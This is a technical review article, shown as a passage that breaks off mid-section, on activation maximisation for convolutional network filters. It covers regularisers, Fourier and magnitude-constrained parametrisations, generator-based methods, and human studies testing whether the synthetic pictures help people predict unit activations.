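# Activation maximisation for convolutional filters, and why it works poorly on signal data

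## Filters, signals and the question activation maximisation asks

Activation maximisation is a technique for finding out what one part of a trained neural network responds to. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a heart recording, into an output, such as a label, through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training on examples sets the weights, which are the numbers used in that arithmetic, so no programmer decided what a given part of the network should do. Activation maximisation keeps the weights fixed and searches for the input that gives one chosen part, the unit, its highest activation, which is the number the unit produces. The input it finds is called the unit's preferred input.

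Researchers developed activation maximisation on networks that process images, where the preferred input is often something people can name, such as stripes, fur or an eye. Convolutional networks also process signals, which are sequences of measurements over time, such as readings from an accelerometer, an electrode on the scalp or a sensor on an engine. For signals, the preferred input is often noise, a plain oscillation or a wave far larger than any sensor would record.

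### A convolutional layer by hand

A convolutional layer holds a set of filters. Each filter is a short list of weights that the layer slides along the input. At every stop the layer multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. Take a filter with the weights (−1, 2, −1) and an input of eight numbers, (0, 1, 4, 1, 0, 0, 3, 3):

| Position | Numbers under the filter | Sum | Response |
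|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 4 | 0 + 2 − 4 | −2 |
| 2 | 1, 4, 1 | −1 + 8 − 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 4, 1, 0 | −4 + 2 − 0 | −2 |
| 4 | 1, 0, 0 | −1 + 0 − 0 | −1 |
| 5 | 0, 0, 3 | 0 + 0 − 3 | −3 |
| 6 | 0, 3, 3 | 0 + 6 − 3 | 3 |

The last column is the filter's feature map: the list of its responses at every position. An input of *W* numbers and a filter of *w* weights give *W* − *w* + 1 responses, here six, though many networks pad the ends of the input with zeros to keep the length unchanged. If the input moves two places to the right, the feature map moves with it. (In signal processing, "convolution" normally means running the filter backwards along the signal. Neural networks skip the reversal.)

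The response is largest where a lone peak lies under the filter. *Convolutions*, a set of lecture slides by Fleuret, describes such a filter as a crude "template matcher". It is crude because the response depends on the size of the input values as well as on how well they fit the weights. A step of (0, 30, 30) fits the peak filter poorly but scores 30, five times as much as the small, well-matched peak in the table.

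Next, the network usually applies a function with the name ReLU, for rectified linear unit, which turns negative values into zero and leaves the rest alone. The feature map becomes (0, 6, 0, 0, 0, 3). Layers also tend to add a constant *b*, the bias, before this step. For a three-weight filter on an input *x*, the activation at position *i* is then

aᵢ = max(0, w₁xᵢ + w₂xᵢ₊₁ + w₃xᵢ₊₂ + b).

A second layer applies the same operation to the first layer's feature maps. Suppose one of its filters has weights (1, 0, 1). Given the signal (0, 1, 0, 1, 0), the peak filter responds with (2, −2, 2), ReLU makes that (2, 0, 2), and the second filter adds the outer two values to give 4. It responds to two peaks with a gap between them. Its weights apply to peak responses rather than signal samples, so we can't plot them and read the result as a waveform. Interpreting the weights is much harder in a real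 network. If the first layer has 16 filters, a second-layer filter of width three has 48 weights, three for each of the 16 feature maps.

Without ReLU, the two layers above would collapse into a single filter of five weights, (−1, 2, −2, 2, −1), which one could plot. ReLU makes the parts of the sum that drop out depend on the input, so no fixed list of weights describes what the second-layer unit does. For example, the signal (0, 1, 0, 0, 3) gives −1 through the collapsed filter but 2 through the two layers with ReLU.

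An intermediate layer is any layer between the input and the network's final output. This includes the first layer, but the filters that need explaining are in deeper layers. First-layer filters are easy to interpret because their weights multiply the raw signal directly.

Depth also widens a unit's receptive field, the stretch of input that can affect it. One response of the peak filter depends on three samples, and one response of the filter above it depends on five. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives the general rule. If every filter moves one place at a time, the receptive field is the sum of (filter width − 1) over all the layers, plus 1, so three layers of three-weight filters cover seven samples. Many networks use larger steps, or strides, and each layer's term in the sum is then multiplied by the product of the strides in the layers before it.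 With a stride of 2 in the first two layers, the same three filters cover 2 + 4 + 8 + 1 = 15 samples.

### What a signal is made of

The duration of 15 samples depends on the sampling rate, which is the number of measurements per second, in hertz (Hz). They last 15 milliseconds at 1,000 Hz and 300 milliseconds at 50 Hz.

*The Sampling Theorem*, a chapter section from a textbook on digital signal processing, gives the example of a sine wave that completes 90 cycles per second (90 Hz), sampled 1,000 times per second. Each cycle gets 11.1 samples, enough to reconstruct the wave exactly. A sampled signal can only represent frequencies up to half the sampling rate, which here is 500 Hz. A 950 Hz wave sampled at this rate appears in the data as a 50 Hz wave. The 15-sample unit described earlier covers a little more than one cycle of the 90 Hz wave, but only a short slope of a 10 Hz wave, which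 has 100 samples per cycle.

The wave's amplitude is how far it swings from its middle value. Its power spectrum shows how its energy is divided among frequencies. To compute the spectrum, we compare the signal with sine waves of every frequency (the Fourier transform) and square the strength of each match. The 90 Hz wave produces a single spike at 90 Hz. Doubling the amplitude makes the spike four times as high. Starting the wave a few milliseconds later doesn't change the power spectrum, because it contains no information about timing.

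*The Power Spectrum (Part 1)*, a teaching notebook, analyses two seconds of electroencephalogram (EEG), the voltage that brain activity produces at the scalp, sampled at 1,000 Hz. That makes 2,000 numbers from one electrode. The full recording has ten minutes of data from 21 electrodes, or 12.6 million numbers. Each electrode is a channel, as is each of the three axes of an accelerometer. A filter in the first layer has separate weights for every channel and slides along time only, so a filter three samples long has 63 weights on this EEG.

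A plot of the two seconds shows a strong, very regular rhythm of about 60 cycles per second (Hz). The electrode picked it up from the mains current, which alternates at 60 Hz in North America. The rhythm falls between 40 and 80 Hz, a range that interests neuroscientists because they think rhythms in it matter for cognition.

### Explaining a unit and explaining a prediction

Activation maximisation looks for the input that makes a unit respond most, among all possible inputs and not just recorded ones. For a first-layer filter, the size of the input must be limited, because doubling the input doubles the response. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) points out that, among inputs of equal size, such a filter always responds most to a scaled copy of itself, so no search is needed. In the table above, the stretch (1, 4, 1) scored 6. A copy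 of the filter scaled to the same size (the square root of the summed squares), roughly (−1.7, 3.5, −1.7), scores 10.4. No such formula exists for an intermediate filter, so a computer has to find the input that maximises its response by adjusting a trial input step by step.

Attribution starts with a given input and marks which parts of it mattered for the network's output, or for the activation of a unit inside the network. For the stretch (1, 4, 1), the three products were −1, 8 and −1, so the middle number accounts for the response and its neighbours slightly reduced it. This is accurate for this input, but it doesn't show that the filter would have responded more strongly if the neighbours had been negative. The preferred input does show this, but its negative flanks appear nowhere in the data, and it explains little about why the network reacted to this particular stretch.

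Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert make the same distinction in *Feature Visualization* (2017), using the title phrase for activation maximisation and related methods. They warn that the vocabulary is unsettled and that some papers have used "feature visualization" to mean attribution. Shickel and Rashidi's review of methods for sequential data, *Sequential Interpretability* (2020), similarly separates methods that examine neurons and layers from methods that trace a prediction back to time steps.

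The unit can be one position in a feature map, where only the samples in its receptive field affect its response. It can also be the whole feature map, with the responses at all positions added or averaged, or one of the network's outputs, such as the score for "walking" in a network that classifies movement. Studies differ in which kind they maximise, so readers need to know the kind before comparing preferred inputs across studies.

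Erhan and colleagues introduced the method on two older types of network, deep belief nets and stacked autoencoders, trained on handwritten digits and small patches of natural images. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied it to a convolutional network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, but maximised class scores rather than intermediate filters. The same paper introduced the saliency map, a widely used form of attribution, which is one reason activation maximisation and attribution are easy to confuse.

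Researchers still use the method on images. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, applied it to the intermediate layers of several image networks. In MobileNet, they found edges and fine textures in the early layers, repeating patterns such as honeycombs in the middle layers, and textures like fur and eyes towards the end. The method assumes, as Erhan and colleagues stated at the outset, that the input can be displayed and means something to a person. Signals can be displayed, but it is doubtful that they mean something to a person.

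### Why explain a filter in a signal network at all

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on Time Series Data* (Rojat, Puget and colleagues, 2021) reports that many methods for signals explain predictions by highlighting parts of the input. Predictions are what affect a patient or a driver, but there are also good reasons to examine the filters.

One reason to find out what a filter responds to is to catch a network that relies on artefacts, which are features of the data that come from the equipment rather than the thing under study. Suppose the 60 Hz hum in the EEG example were stronger in the ward with the sickest patients. A network could then score well in testing with a filter tuned to the hum, and fail at another hospital. An attribution map might show the whole recording as important, because the hum runs throughout. A description of the filter as "responds to 60 Hz" would reveal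 the problem immediately.

That case is hypothetical. The closest real example in Shickel and Rashidi's review is a study of driving styles by Dong and colleagues, whose network processed GPS traces. Some of its units responded to turns and changes of speed, and others to what looked like GPS failures. Units of the latter kind may carry information about the receiver but not the driver.

People also want to compare what a network has learned with what doctors or engineers already know. The review describes two studies, by Che and colleagues and by Kale and colleagues, of networks that predict disease from several physiological measurements at once. The researchers took the inputs that most strongly activated the hidden units and looked for patterns typical of particular diseases. A match with known physiology offers some reassurance, but only an expert can tell whether a mismatch is a discovery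 or a fault.

These three studies show that single units in signal networks can respond to things an expert recognises, so a good method has something to find. They are not evidence for activation maximisation itself, because the researchers looked up recorded data that activated the units strongly and did not synthesise anything. The networks were also not convolutional.

The third reason is to find filters the network could do without. *TSViz* (Siddiqui, Mercier and colleagues, 2018) presents a toolkit for inspecting convolutional networks on time series. One of its test networks had 16, 32 and 64 filters in its three convolutional layers. The toolkit scores each filter by how much a small change in its feature map would alter the network's output. Many filters contributed nothing to a given prediction, though a filter that is idle for one recording may be essential for another. Others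 fell into clusters with similar patterns of activation. The paper proposes removing filters that respond only to very specific inputs, on the grounds that they contribute to overfitting, where a network memorises its training data.

Trimming is also the task that least requires a preferred input. An influence score like the one in *TSViz* measures how much a filter matters without identifying what it responds to. The forecasting model in *STeP-TS* (2026) shares a small set of filters among all its input variables, and whole convolutional layers can be removed to save computation. *STeP-TS* leaves the analysis of what each filter contributes to future work.

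## Producing a preferred image for an intermediate filter

Neuroscientists often find out what a brain cell responds to by presenting many stimuli and recording which ones make it fire. In 1959 Hubel and Wiesel found a cell in a cat's visual cortex that fired for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, trace activation maximisation to this approach. In activation maximisation, a computer constructs the stimulus instead of choosing it from an existing set.

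The procedure is to choose a number to maximise, choose a starting image, repeatedly change the image to increase the number, and then stop. In this basic form it mostly produces noise, so much of the research since 2009 has tried to steer it towards images that people can interpret.

### Choosing the number to maximise

The search needs a single number *f*(*x*) for each image *x*, but a filter in an image network produces a grid of responses. One option is the response at a single position, which confines the pattern to one patch and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. Another is the mean of the feature map, to which every position contributes, so the search tends to tile the picture with copies of the pattern. Most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization* come from this whole-map objective. Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *DORA*, mention the map's maximum as an alternative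 to its mean, with the choice depending on the purpose of the analysis.

To produce a picture of a whole class, researchers must also choose whether to maximise the class's logit or its probability. The logit is the raw score that a classifier's last layer gives the class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If two classes have logits of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73%. Lowering the second logit to −3 raises this to 99%, although the evidence for the first class hasn't changed. A search that maximises the probability can therefore succeed by removing signs of the other classes. *Feature Visualization* reports better pictures from maximising logits, but notes that the reason may instead be that softmax is harder to optimise through. The issue doesn't arise for intermediate filters, because researchers maximise their activations directly.

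### Climbing from a starting image

With the objective fixed, the preferred image is

x* = argmaxₓ [ f(x) − λR(x) ].

*R* is the regulariser, which is large for unwanted images, and λ sets how much it counts. The search usually starts from random noise and repeats the update

x ← x + η · ∂/∂x [ f(x) − λR(x) ].

The gradient, ∂/∂x, gives how much the bracketed expression would rise for a small increase in each pixel. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the weights instead of the pixels.

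For the filter (−1, 2, −1) from the earlier example, the gradient is also (−1, 2, −1) where the filter's response is positive, since ReLU leaves positive values unchanged. The input (1, 2, 0) gives an activation of 3. One step with η = 0.1 and no regulariser changes the input to (0.9, 2.2, −0.1) and raises the activation to 3.6. Each further step adds another 0.6, so the input turns into an ever larger copy of the filter and the search never converges. From (1, 0, 1), the search can't start because the sum is −2, which ReLU turns into zero, and a small change to any sample leaves the activation at zero.

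In a deep network, the gradient changes as the image changes, and the search can end at any of many local maxima, which are images that no small change improves even though better ones exist. Different starting noise can therefore produce different pictures. Carloni (2025), in *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, considers this useful because the variation can show different aspects of what a unit has learned. Some researchers start from a real photograph or an average of several, which draws the result towards the starting image.

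Most searches stop after a fixed number of steps. *Feature Visualization* used 2,560 steps, with a learning rate of 0.05 and Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each variable. Zhu and Cangelosi used 1,000. Neither number is the point at which the search reached a maximum, and in the 2017 experiments the result kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially. A published preferred image therefore comes from an unfinished search, and it depends on the starting image, the learning rate and the step count as well as on the filter.

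### Why the plain search returns noise

Without a regulariser, the typical result is a dense speckle in which brightness jumps from one pixel to the next. The unit responds strongly to this image, but nobody can say what it depicts. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (Miao and Matveev, 2025) lists extreme pixel values and structured high-frequency patterns among the faults of the plain method.

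*Feature Visualization* says the causes are only partly clear, but points to strides and pooling (merging neighbouring responses into one) as an important part. For example, a filter with weights (1, 1, 1) adds up three neighbouring samples. If it moves two samples at a time (a stride of two), it covers samples 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 7 and so on. Sample 3 is counted twice and sample 4 only once, so the gradient of the summed responses is 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2 and so on. A search that follows this gradient produces a sawtooth at the highest frequency the signal can hold, even though the weights don't favour one. Deep networks stack several such layers, and each adds its own pattern.

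The number of pixels also matters. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If each one changes by an amount too small to notice, in whichever direction raises the activation, the small gains can add up to a large one. Adversarial examples work this way. They are images with changes that people can't see but that make a network choose the wrong label, and attackers can find them with much the same gradient steps. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) notes that the speckle is less common in networks that resist adversarial examples.

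The search is working correctly when it produces noise, because the network really does respond to that noise. This may matter to someone who worries about attacks, but it is little help in understanding how the unit behaves on photographs. A regulariser narrows the search to plausible images, and every regulariser builds in an assumption about what plausible images look like.

### Penalties, blurring and random shifts

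The simplest regulariser, R(x) = ‖x‖², penalises the sum of the squared pixel values. For the peak filter with weights *w*, the gradient becomes w − 2λx, which reaches zero at x = w/(2λ). With λ = 0.5 the preferred input is (−1, 2, −1), and with λ = 0.05 it is (−10, 20, −10). The search now has an end point, but the filter determines only the shape of the preferred input, while the analyst sets its amplitude by choosing λ. A norm penalty also treats coarse and fine patterns alike, so it does little to reduce speckle.

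Total variation targets speckle by adding up the absolute differences between neighbours. Mahendran and Vedaldi introduced it to this field in 2015. For three samples it is |x₂ − x₁| + |x₃ − x₂|. The peak filter's response can be written as (x₂ − x₁) + (x₂ − x₃), which equals the total variation of any three samples with a peak in the middle. If the penalty's weight λ is below 1, the penalty removes part of the gain from a peak. If λ is above 1, a flat line scores best and the preferred input is blank. The penalty cannot distinguish noise from the detail that the filter detects.

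Blurring the image after every step has a similar effect. It penalises detail increasingly with frequency and removes edges along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which averages a pixel only with neighbours of similar brightness, preserves edges somewhat better. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) obtained more recognisable pictures by combining several regularisers.

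Another method is to randomly shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the filter after these changes can build up. In the stride example, a shift of one sample swaps the positions that lie under two stops with those under one. Averaged over the shifted and unshifted versions, the gradient is the same everywhere and the sawtooth disappears. *Feature Visualization* padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 and cropped the padding. *SALVE* (2025) still uses much the same sequence, combined with a norm penalty and total variation.

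The transformations lower the activation that the search reaches. When Fel and colleagues removed them from an otherwise identical search on FlexiViT, a recent image network, the mean class score rose from 3.2 to 12.4, but the pictures became less like real images on both of the study's measures. Using the transformations also assumes that a small shift or rotation shouldn't matter, which is wrong for a unit that depends on exact position or orientation.

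### Searching over waves instead of pixels

An image, like a signal, is a sum of waves, and the search can adjust the waves instead of the pixels. This is the Fourier parametrisation of *Feature Visualization*. Each wave has a complex coefficient *z* = *a* + *ib*, and the image is

x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z),

where F⁻¹ adds the waves together and *w* here is a list of fixed scaling factors, larger for coarse waves than for fine ones. (The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry.)

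The scaling factor multiplies both the gradient that reaches *z* and the change in *z* on the way back to the image. Under plain gradient ascent, a wave with a factor of 0.1 therefore changes a hundredth as fast as a wave with a factor of 1. Fine detail can still form if the gradient keeps pointing towards it, but it no longer dominates the early steps. The 2017 work set the factors so that all frequencies would have equal energy in natural images. It also separated the red, green and blue channels in a similar way, because their values tend to rise and fall together.

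This kind of rescaling is called preconditioning in optimisation. It changes the path of the search but not the set of maxima. Olah and colleagues were unsure whether it only speeds up the search or also leads it to different maxima, but they saw less speckle when they used it with every other regulariser turned off.

The technique is still in use. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) maximises the mean of a feature map in this way, with small penalties on the Fourier coefficients and the pixel values. The pixel penalty is meant to produce dark backgrounds, an assumption that would not suit ordinary photographs.

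Speckle still appears on deeper networks. Fel and colleagues averaged the spectra of pictures produced for all 1,000 classes of a vision transformer, a network that compares patches of an image with one another instead of sliding filters over it. The pictures had far more energy at high frequencies than photographs do. The older networks LeNet and VGG didn't show this excess. To correct it, Fel and colleagues proposed magnitude-constrained optimisation (MACO), which writes each coefficient as *z* = *r*e^{iφ}. The magnitude *r* is the strength of the wave, the square root of its entry in the power spectrum. The phase φ determines where its crests fall. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over a large set of photographs and searches over the phases alone, which halves the number of variables and removes the need to choose λ. The only transformations it keeps are random cropping and added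 noise.

The choice is based on experiments in which people recognised objects mainly by phase. Fel and colleagues generated pictures for one network's classes and tested them on six other networks. The six networks classified ResNetV2's pictures as the intended class in 82 to 97% of cases with MACO and in 20 to 64% with the older Fourier method. The test covered only class outputs, so pictures of intermediate filters may not have improved as much.

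MACO also cannot produce some correct preferred images. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a unit may respond to something with an unnatural spectrum, including a spurious feature that an analyst would want to discover. If a filter responds most strongly to a single narrow band of frequencies, no choice of phases can concentrate the image's energy in that band.

### Matching the responses to real images

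In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) look for an image that produces the same distribution of responses inside the network as real images do, instead of maximising activation. For an intermediate filter, the real images are the 50 small patches of training photographs that activate it most, with at most one from each photograph.

VITAL sorts the responses of each image by size, pairs them in order, and takes the mean squared difference as the error to reduce. Suppose a feature map in an earlier layer has the responses (5, 0, 4, 7) for the synthetic image and (0, 6, 1, 0) for a real patch. Sorted, they are (0, 4, 5, 7) and (0, 0, 1, 6), which gives an error of 8.25. Most of it comes from the 4 and the 5, which are paired with 0 and 1. The synthetic image has three strong responses where the real patch has one because the search has tiled the picture with copies of a pattern, and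 reducing the error removes the extra copies.

Real patches also contain content irrelevant to the filter. Patches that activate a beak detector may include grass, and matching every response would add grass to the generated image. VITAL therefore weights each response by its relevance to the filter. It calculates this relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that passes a unit's activation back through the network and divides it among the earlier units.

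For class pictures, the comparison included DeepInversion, an older method that also matches feature statistics but can't depict intermediate units. Görgün and colleagues checked how often the network under study, a ResNet50, assigned each picture to the intended class. They then repeated the test with CLIP, a separate model that links images to text:

| Pictures from | Correct, ResNet50 | Correct, CLIP |
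|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | not reported | 69.1% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| DeepInversion | 100.0% | 29.9% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| Fourier parametrisation | 21.3% | 6.7% |

The CLIP column is the better evidence, because no method in the table optimised for CLIP. MACO's 29% is far below the 82 to 97% that Fel and colleagues measured on other networks. The two studies also used different settings, and the gap suggests that results depend heavily on both the target network and the settings.

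For intermediate units the improvement is smaller. Görgün and colleagues took 90 units of the ResNet50 and compared their activations for synthetic pictures with those for the 50 real images that activated each unit most. In this test, pictures from activation maximisation usually activated the units less than the real images did. On average, a MACO picture produced the higher activation in about 26% of pairings and a Fourier picture in 31%, while a VITAL picture did so in 56%. In a separate test with 42 people, participants who saw VITAL pictures of intermediate units predicted the units' behaviour correctly 95% of the time, against 89% with MACO.

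VITAL needs suitable real images, and its output follows them closely. Adding 20 images from outside the class to the reference set lowered the CLIP score from 66.6% to 47.3%, although the ResNet50 still assigned nearly every picture to the intended class. Sorting also discards position, which damages local structure. In one picture, for example, a Persian cat had an unrealistic face. A picture of an intermediate unit takes two to three minutes to produce, compared with about 25 seconds for MACO's class pictures. VITAL's main limitation is that it summarises patches that already activate a filter, so it is poorly suited to finding a preference for patterns absent from the data.

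### Letting a generator draw the picture

A stronger restriction is to search only among images that a second network, a generator, can produce. In 2016 Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator that turns a code, a list of numbers, into a realistic image. The search adjusts the code *y*, and both networks stay fixed:

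y* = argmaxᵧ [ f(G(y)) − λ‖y‖ ].

The generator *G* had learned to rebuild photographs from a code, the activations of a late layer of the classifier CaffeNet. The researchers also kept each number in the code within the range that real images produce. Codes from earlier, convolutional layers gave repeated fragments instead of whole objects, perhaps because each number in such a code controls only a small patch of the image and nothing coordinates the patches.

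The generator's pictures looked far more realistic than earlier ones. For intermediate units, they often agreed with pictures from an older method with hand-made regularisers, though faces came out badly. In a network that classifies scenes, one unit already known to respond to television screens turned out to respond to people on television too. Image quality fell when the network under study was less like CaffeNet. Nguyen and colleagues chose their settings by the look of the images, and found no correlation between how strongly a picture activated a unit and how recognisable the picture was, so a clear picture is not evidence of a strong response. It is also hard to tell which details come from the filter and which from the generator.

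Newer work replaces the generator with a diffusion model, which starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt that makes Stable Diffusion generate a strongly activating image. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) object in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that prompts can only steer the image towards things that words can describe, whereas many units respond to textures or shapes without a name.

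Their more fundamental criticism of ordinary activation maximisation is that it can produce an unrepresentative image. Maximising f(x) − λR(x) is equivalent to finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(f(x) − λR(x)), so the regulariser acts as a crude model of natural images. With many pixels, however, the most probable image can be quite unlike a typical one. For example, the most probable outcome for 1,000 independent Gaussian noise values, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, is 1,000 zeros. That is a flat line, but no real draw looks flat.

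Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, used a model that predicts brain activity. Images optimised for a brain region that responds to faces raised its predicted activity about four times as much as a photograph of a face. VITAL's tests found the opposite, with synthetic images producing lower activations than real ones. Heavy regularisation and random transformations can keep a search well below the maximum, so activation maximisation does not always produce images with extreme activations.

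Zhou and colleagues therefore sample from a distribution instead of looking for its peak. Their method, EnergyDPS, aims for

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β f(x)),

where *p* is the diffusion model's distribution of natural images. With β = 0 it returns ordinary images. With β = 1, an image whose activation is higher by 3 becomes about 20 times as likely as before, relative to the other. At each denoising step, the computer estimates the finished image, works out how to raise the unit's activation on it, and nudges the process in that direction.

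The tests used 100 features inside DINOv3, a large vision model, with each method tuned to reach a similar activation. Four people rated how clearly each set of four pictures conveyed a shared idea, from 1 to 4. EnergyDPS averaged 2.92 and MACO 1.92. This is a large gain at similar activation, but there were only four raters. Zhou and colleagues concede that a diffusion model of natural images may also hide things that the network uses but photographs rarely contain.

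In *Structured Visual Landscape*, Zhao and Wang (2026) avoid the repeated search for each image. Their system, Vis-Lens, learns a space of image codes organised by activation, so an analyst can change the code directly to get a picture with a higher response. It works for units in networks and regions of the brain, and Zhao and Wang report more realistic images than those from a recent competing method.

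All of these generators depend on a large set of images that people can interpret. Carloni found that simple activation maximisation was insufficient for medical images, where higher accuracy could come with less interpretable pictures. Zhou and colleagues suggest that when people can't interpret the raw data, the generator should model a different representation that people can interpret. In seismic imaging, for example, a map of how fast waves travel underground is easier to understand than the recorded waveforms.

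### What appears at each depth

In image networks, preferred images change with depth in a fairly regular way. In MobileNet, they progress from edges to repeating patterns and then to textures such as fur. Many of the early images resemble Gabor waves, short stripes that fade out at the sides, each at its own angle and spacing. In ResNet50V2, Zhu and Cangelosi found more coherent shapes and object parts in the deeper blocks. A vision transformer's early layers also produced dots, lines and stripes, but by the fifth layer the patterns extended across the whole image, because its units aren't confined to a small receptive field.

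The descriptions of these patterns are the researchers' interpretations of the images, but evidence from other methods is consistent with them. When Görgün and colleagues matched responses only in the early blocks of a ResNet50, the resulting image had the right colours and textures but no objects. Matching deeper blocks added shape and structure, along with more high-frequency noise. Bladon and Bent saw patterns grow larger and more complex from V1 to V4, successive stages of visual processing in the brain. They used the same search settings for every region, which matters because changing the regulariser can also make patterns coarser or finer.

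### One filter, several pictures

A single picture can mislead even when the search works perfectly. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit whose picture seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. Further pictures of the same unit had no eyes, and one had upward curves. The pictures had fur texture in common. Photographs supported this reading, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture close to dog fur.

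To get the extra pictures, Olah and colleagues optimised several at once and added a diversity term to the objective. This term compares how strongly each pair of filters in the layer responds together in each picture, and penalises pictures that give similar results. For one unit, the resulting pictures showed several kinds of ball. The diversity term can also introduce irrelevant details, such as stray eyes, because they make the pictures differ. Alternatively, each search can start from a different real image.

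Some units respond to unrelated things. *Feature Visualization* shows one whose images included cats, foxes and cars. A likely reason is superposition, where a network represents more concepts than it has units by letting concepts share them. A single picture of such a unit may show only one of its subjects, or blend them into something that resembles none of them. VITAL handles this by sorting the patches that activate a unit into clusters and making a picture for each cluster. In a ResNet50, the pictures for one channel showed a burrito and a dog's body, those for another showed a mattress and a racing car, and those for a third showed a submarine, a bottle of lotion and a songbird.

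Looking only at the real image with the highest activation has the same weakness. Bykov and colleagues examined the "Siberian husky" output of a ResNet18. The photograph that activated it most belonged to the class "dogsled" and showed several dogs, and snowy backgrounds also produced high activations. They recommend splitting the data into blocks and taking the image with the highest activation from each, which gives a range of high activations instead of one extreme.

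Since 2025 many researchers have changed which unit they maximise, rather than how many pictures they produce. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active for any one image. *SALVE* maximises these features, and EnergyDPS uses a close variant. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) extends the search to features inside diffusion models, starting from an image already steered towards the feature. Such a feature is more likely than a single filter to have one meaning, but it usually draws on many filters, so its picture doesn't explain what any one of them does.

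## What people learn from preferred images, and how reliable they are

Someone who understands a unit should be able to predict how it will respond to an input they haven't seen. A preferred image is useful if it helps people make such predictions. For more than a decade, though, researchers judged preferred images for intermediate units mainly by how they looked.

### Choosing the photograph that activates a unit

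*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann et al., 2020) reports the first experiment on how well people predict the activations of intermediate units. Each trial concerned one feature map in Inception V1, an image classifier. Participants saw reference images that activate the feature map very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activates it strongly. The reference images were either photographs or synthetic pictures made with the method of *Feature Visualization*. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

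Ten people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second:

| Reference images | Correct with synthetic pictures | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak, first experiment | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strong and nine weak, second experiment | 72% | 91% |
| One strong, second experiment | 64% | 73% |

Participants did little better than guessing without reference images, so the synthetic pictures contain some information about the unit. But the photographs, which Borowski and colleagues included only as a simple baseline, were more helpful in every condition. Participants also gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster and with more confidence when they saw photographs. Some described the synthetic pictures as exhausting to interpret.

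There was little evidence that the synthetic pictures did poorly because participants lacked expertise or because of which feature maps were tested. People with experience of convolutional networks did no better than lay people. Feature maps chosen for their clear pictures gave only slightly higher scores than randomly chosen ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

A more serious objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage because the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to explain how networks behave on natural inputs. That is reasonable for a classifier of photographs, but it means the experiment couldn't measure whether a synthetic image reveals a preference that no photograph shows. The task was also as easy as possible, since the two test photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's activations.

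### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

If a unit responds to feathers, the photographs that activate it most will mainly show birds, and a viewer can't tell whether it responds to the feathers, the beak or the sky. This task doesn't test for that weakness. A synthetic picture should contain only what raises the activation. If it does, it should help people predict how changing part of an image affects the activation.

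Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this on the same network. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit, made two copies, and covered part of each with a plain square of 90 × 90 pixels. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more.

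Five groups of 50 crowdworkers did the task. The group that saw no reference images chose correctly in 60% of trials, and the group that saw synthetic images did so in 67%. The other three groups saw photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. They scored 66 to 67%. The synthetic images therefore had no advantage over the other reference images, even though this task should have suited them best.

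People score above 50% without help because they can guess that a unit responds to the main object in a photograph. The researchers tried two simple rules that ignore the unit. One picks the copy whose square hides less of the main object, and the other picks the one whose square covers the more uniform area. Each was right about 63% of the time, only four percentage points below people who had seen the synthetic pictures.

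Inattention is unlikely to explain the low scores, since the two lead researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the crowdworkers. The fixed size of the square is a more plausible problem, because it may cover only part of the important detail or hide a lot of irrelevant material along with it. Scores also varied widely between units. Participants did well on a unit that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but scored below chance on one in an early layer.

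### Larger and newer networks

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the first task on nine networks to find out whether larger or newer ones are easier to interpret. The smallest was Inception V1, also known as GoogLeNet, which is now more than ten years old and has 6.8 million weights. The largest was ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. The training sets ranged from about one million to 400 million images. The researchers chose 84 units at random from each network, and 30 people judged each unit.

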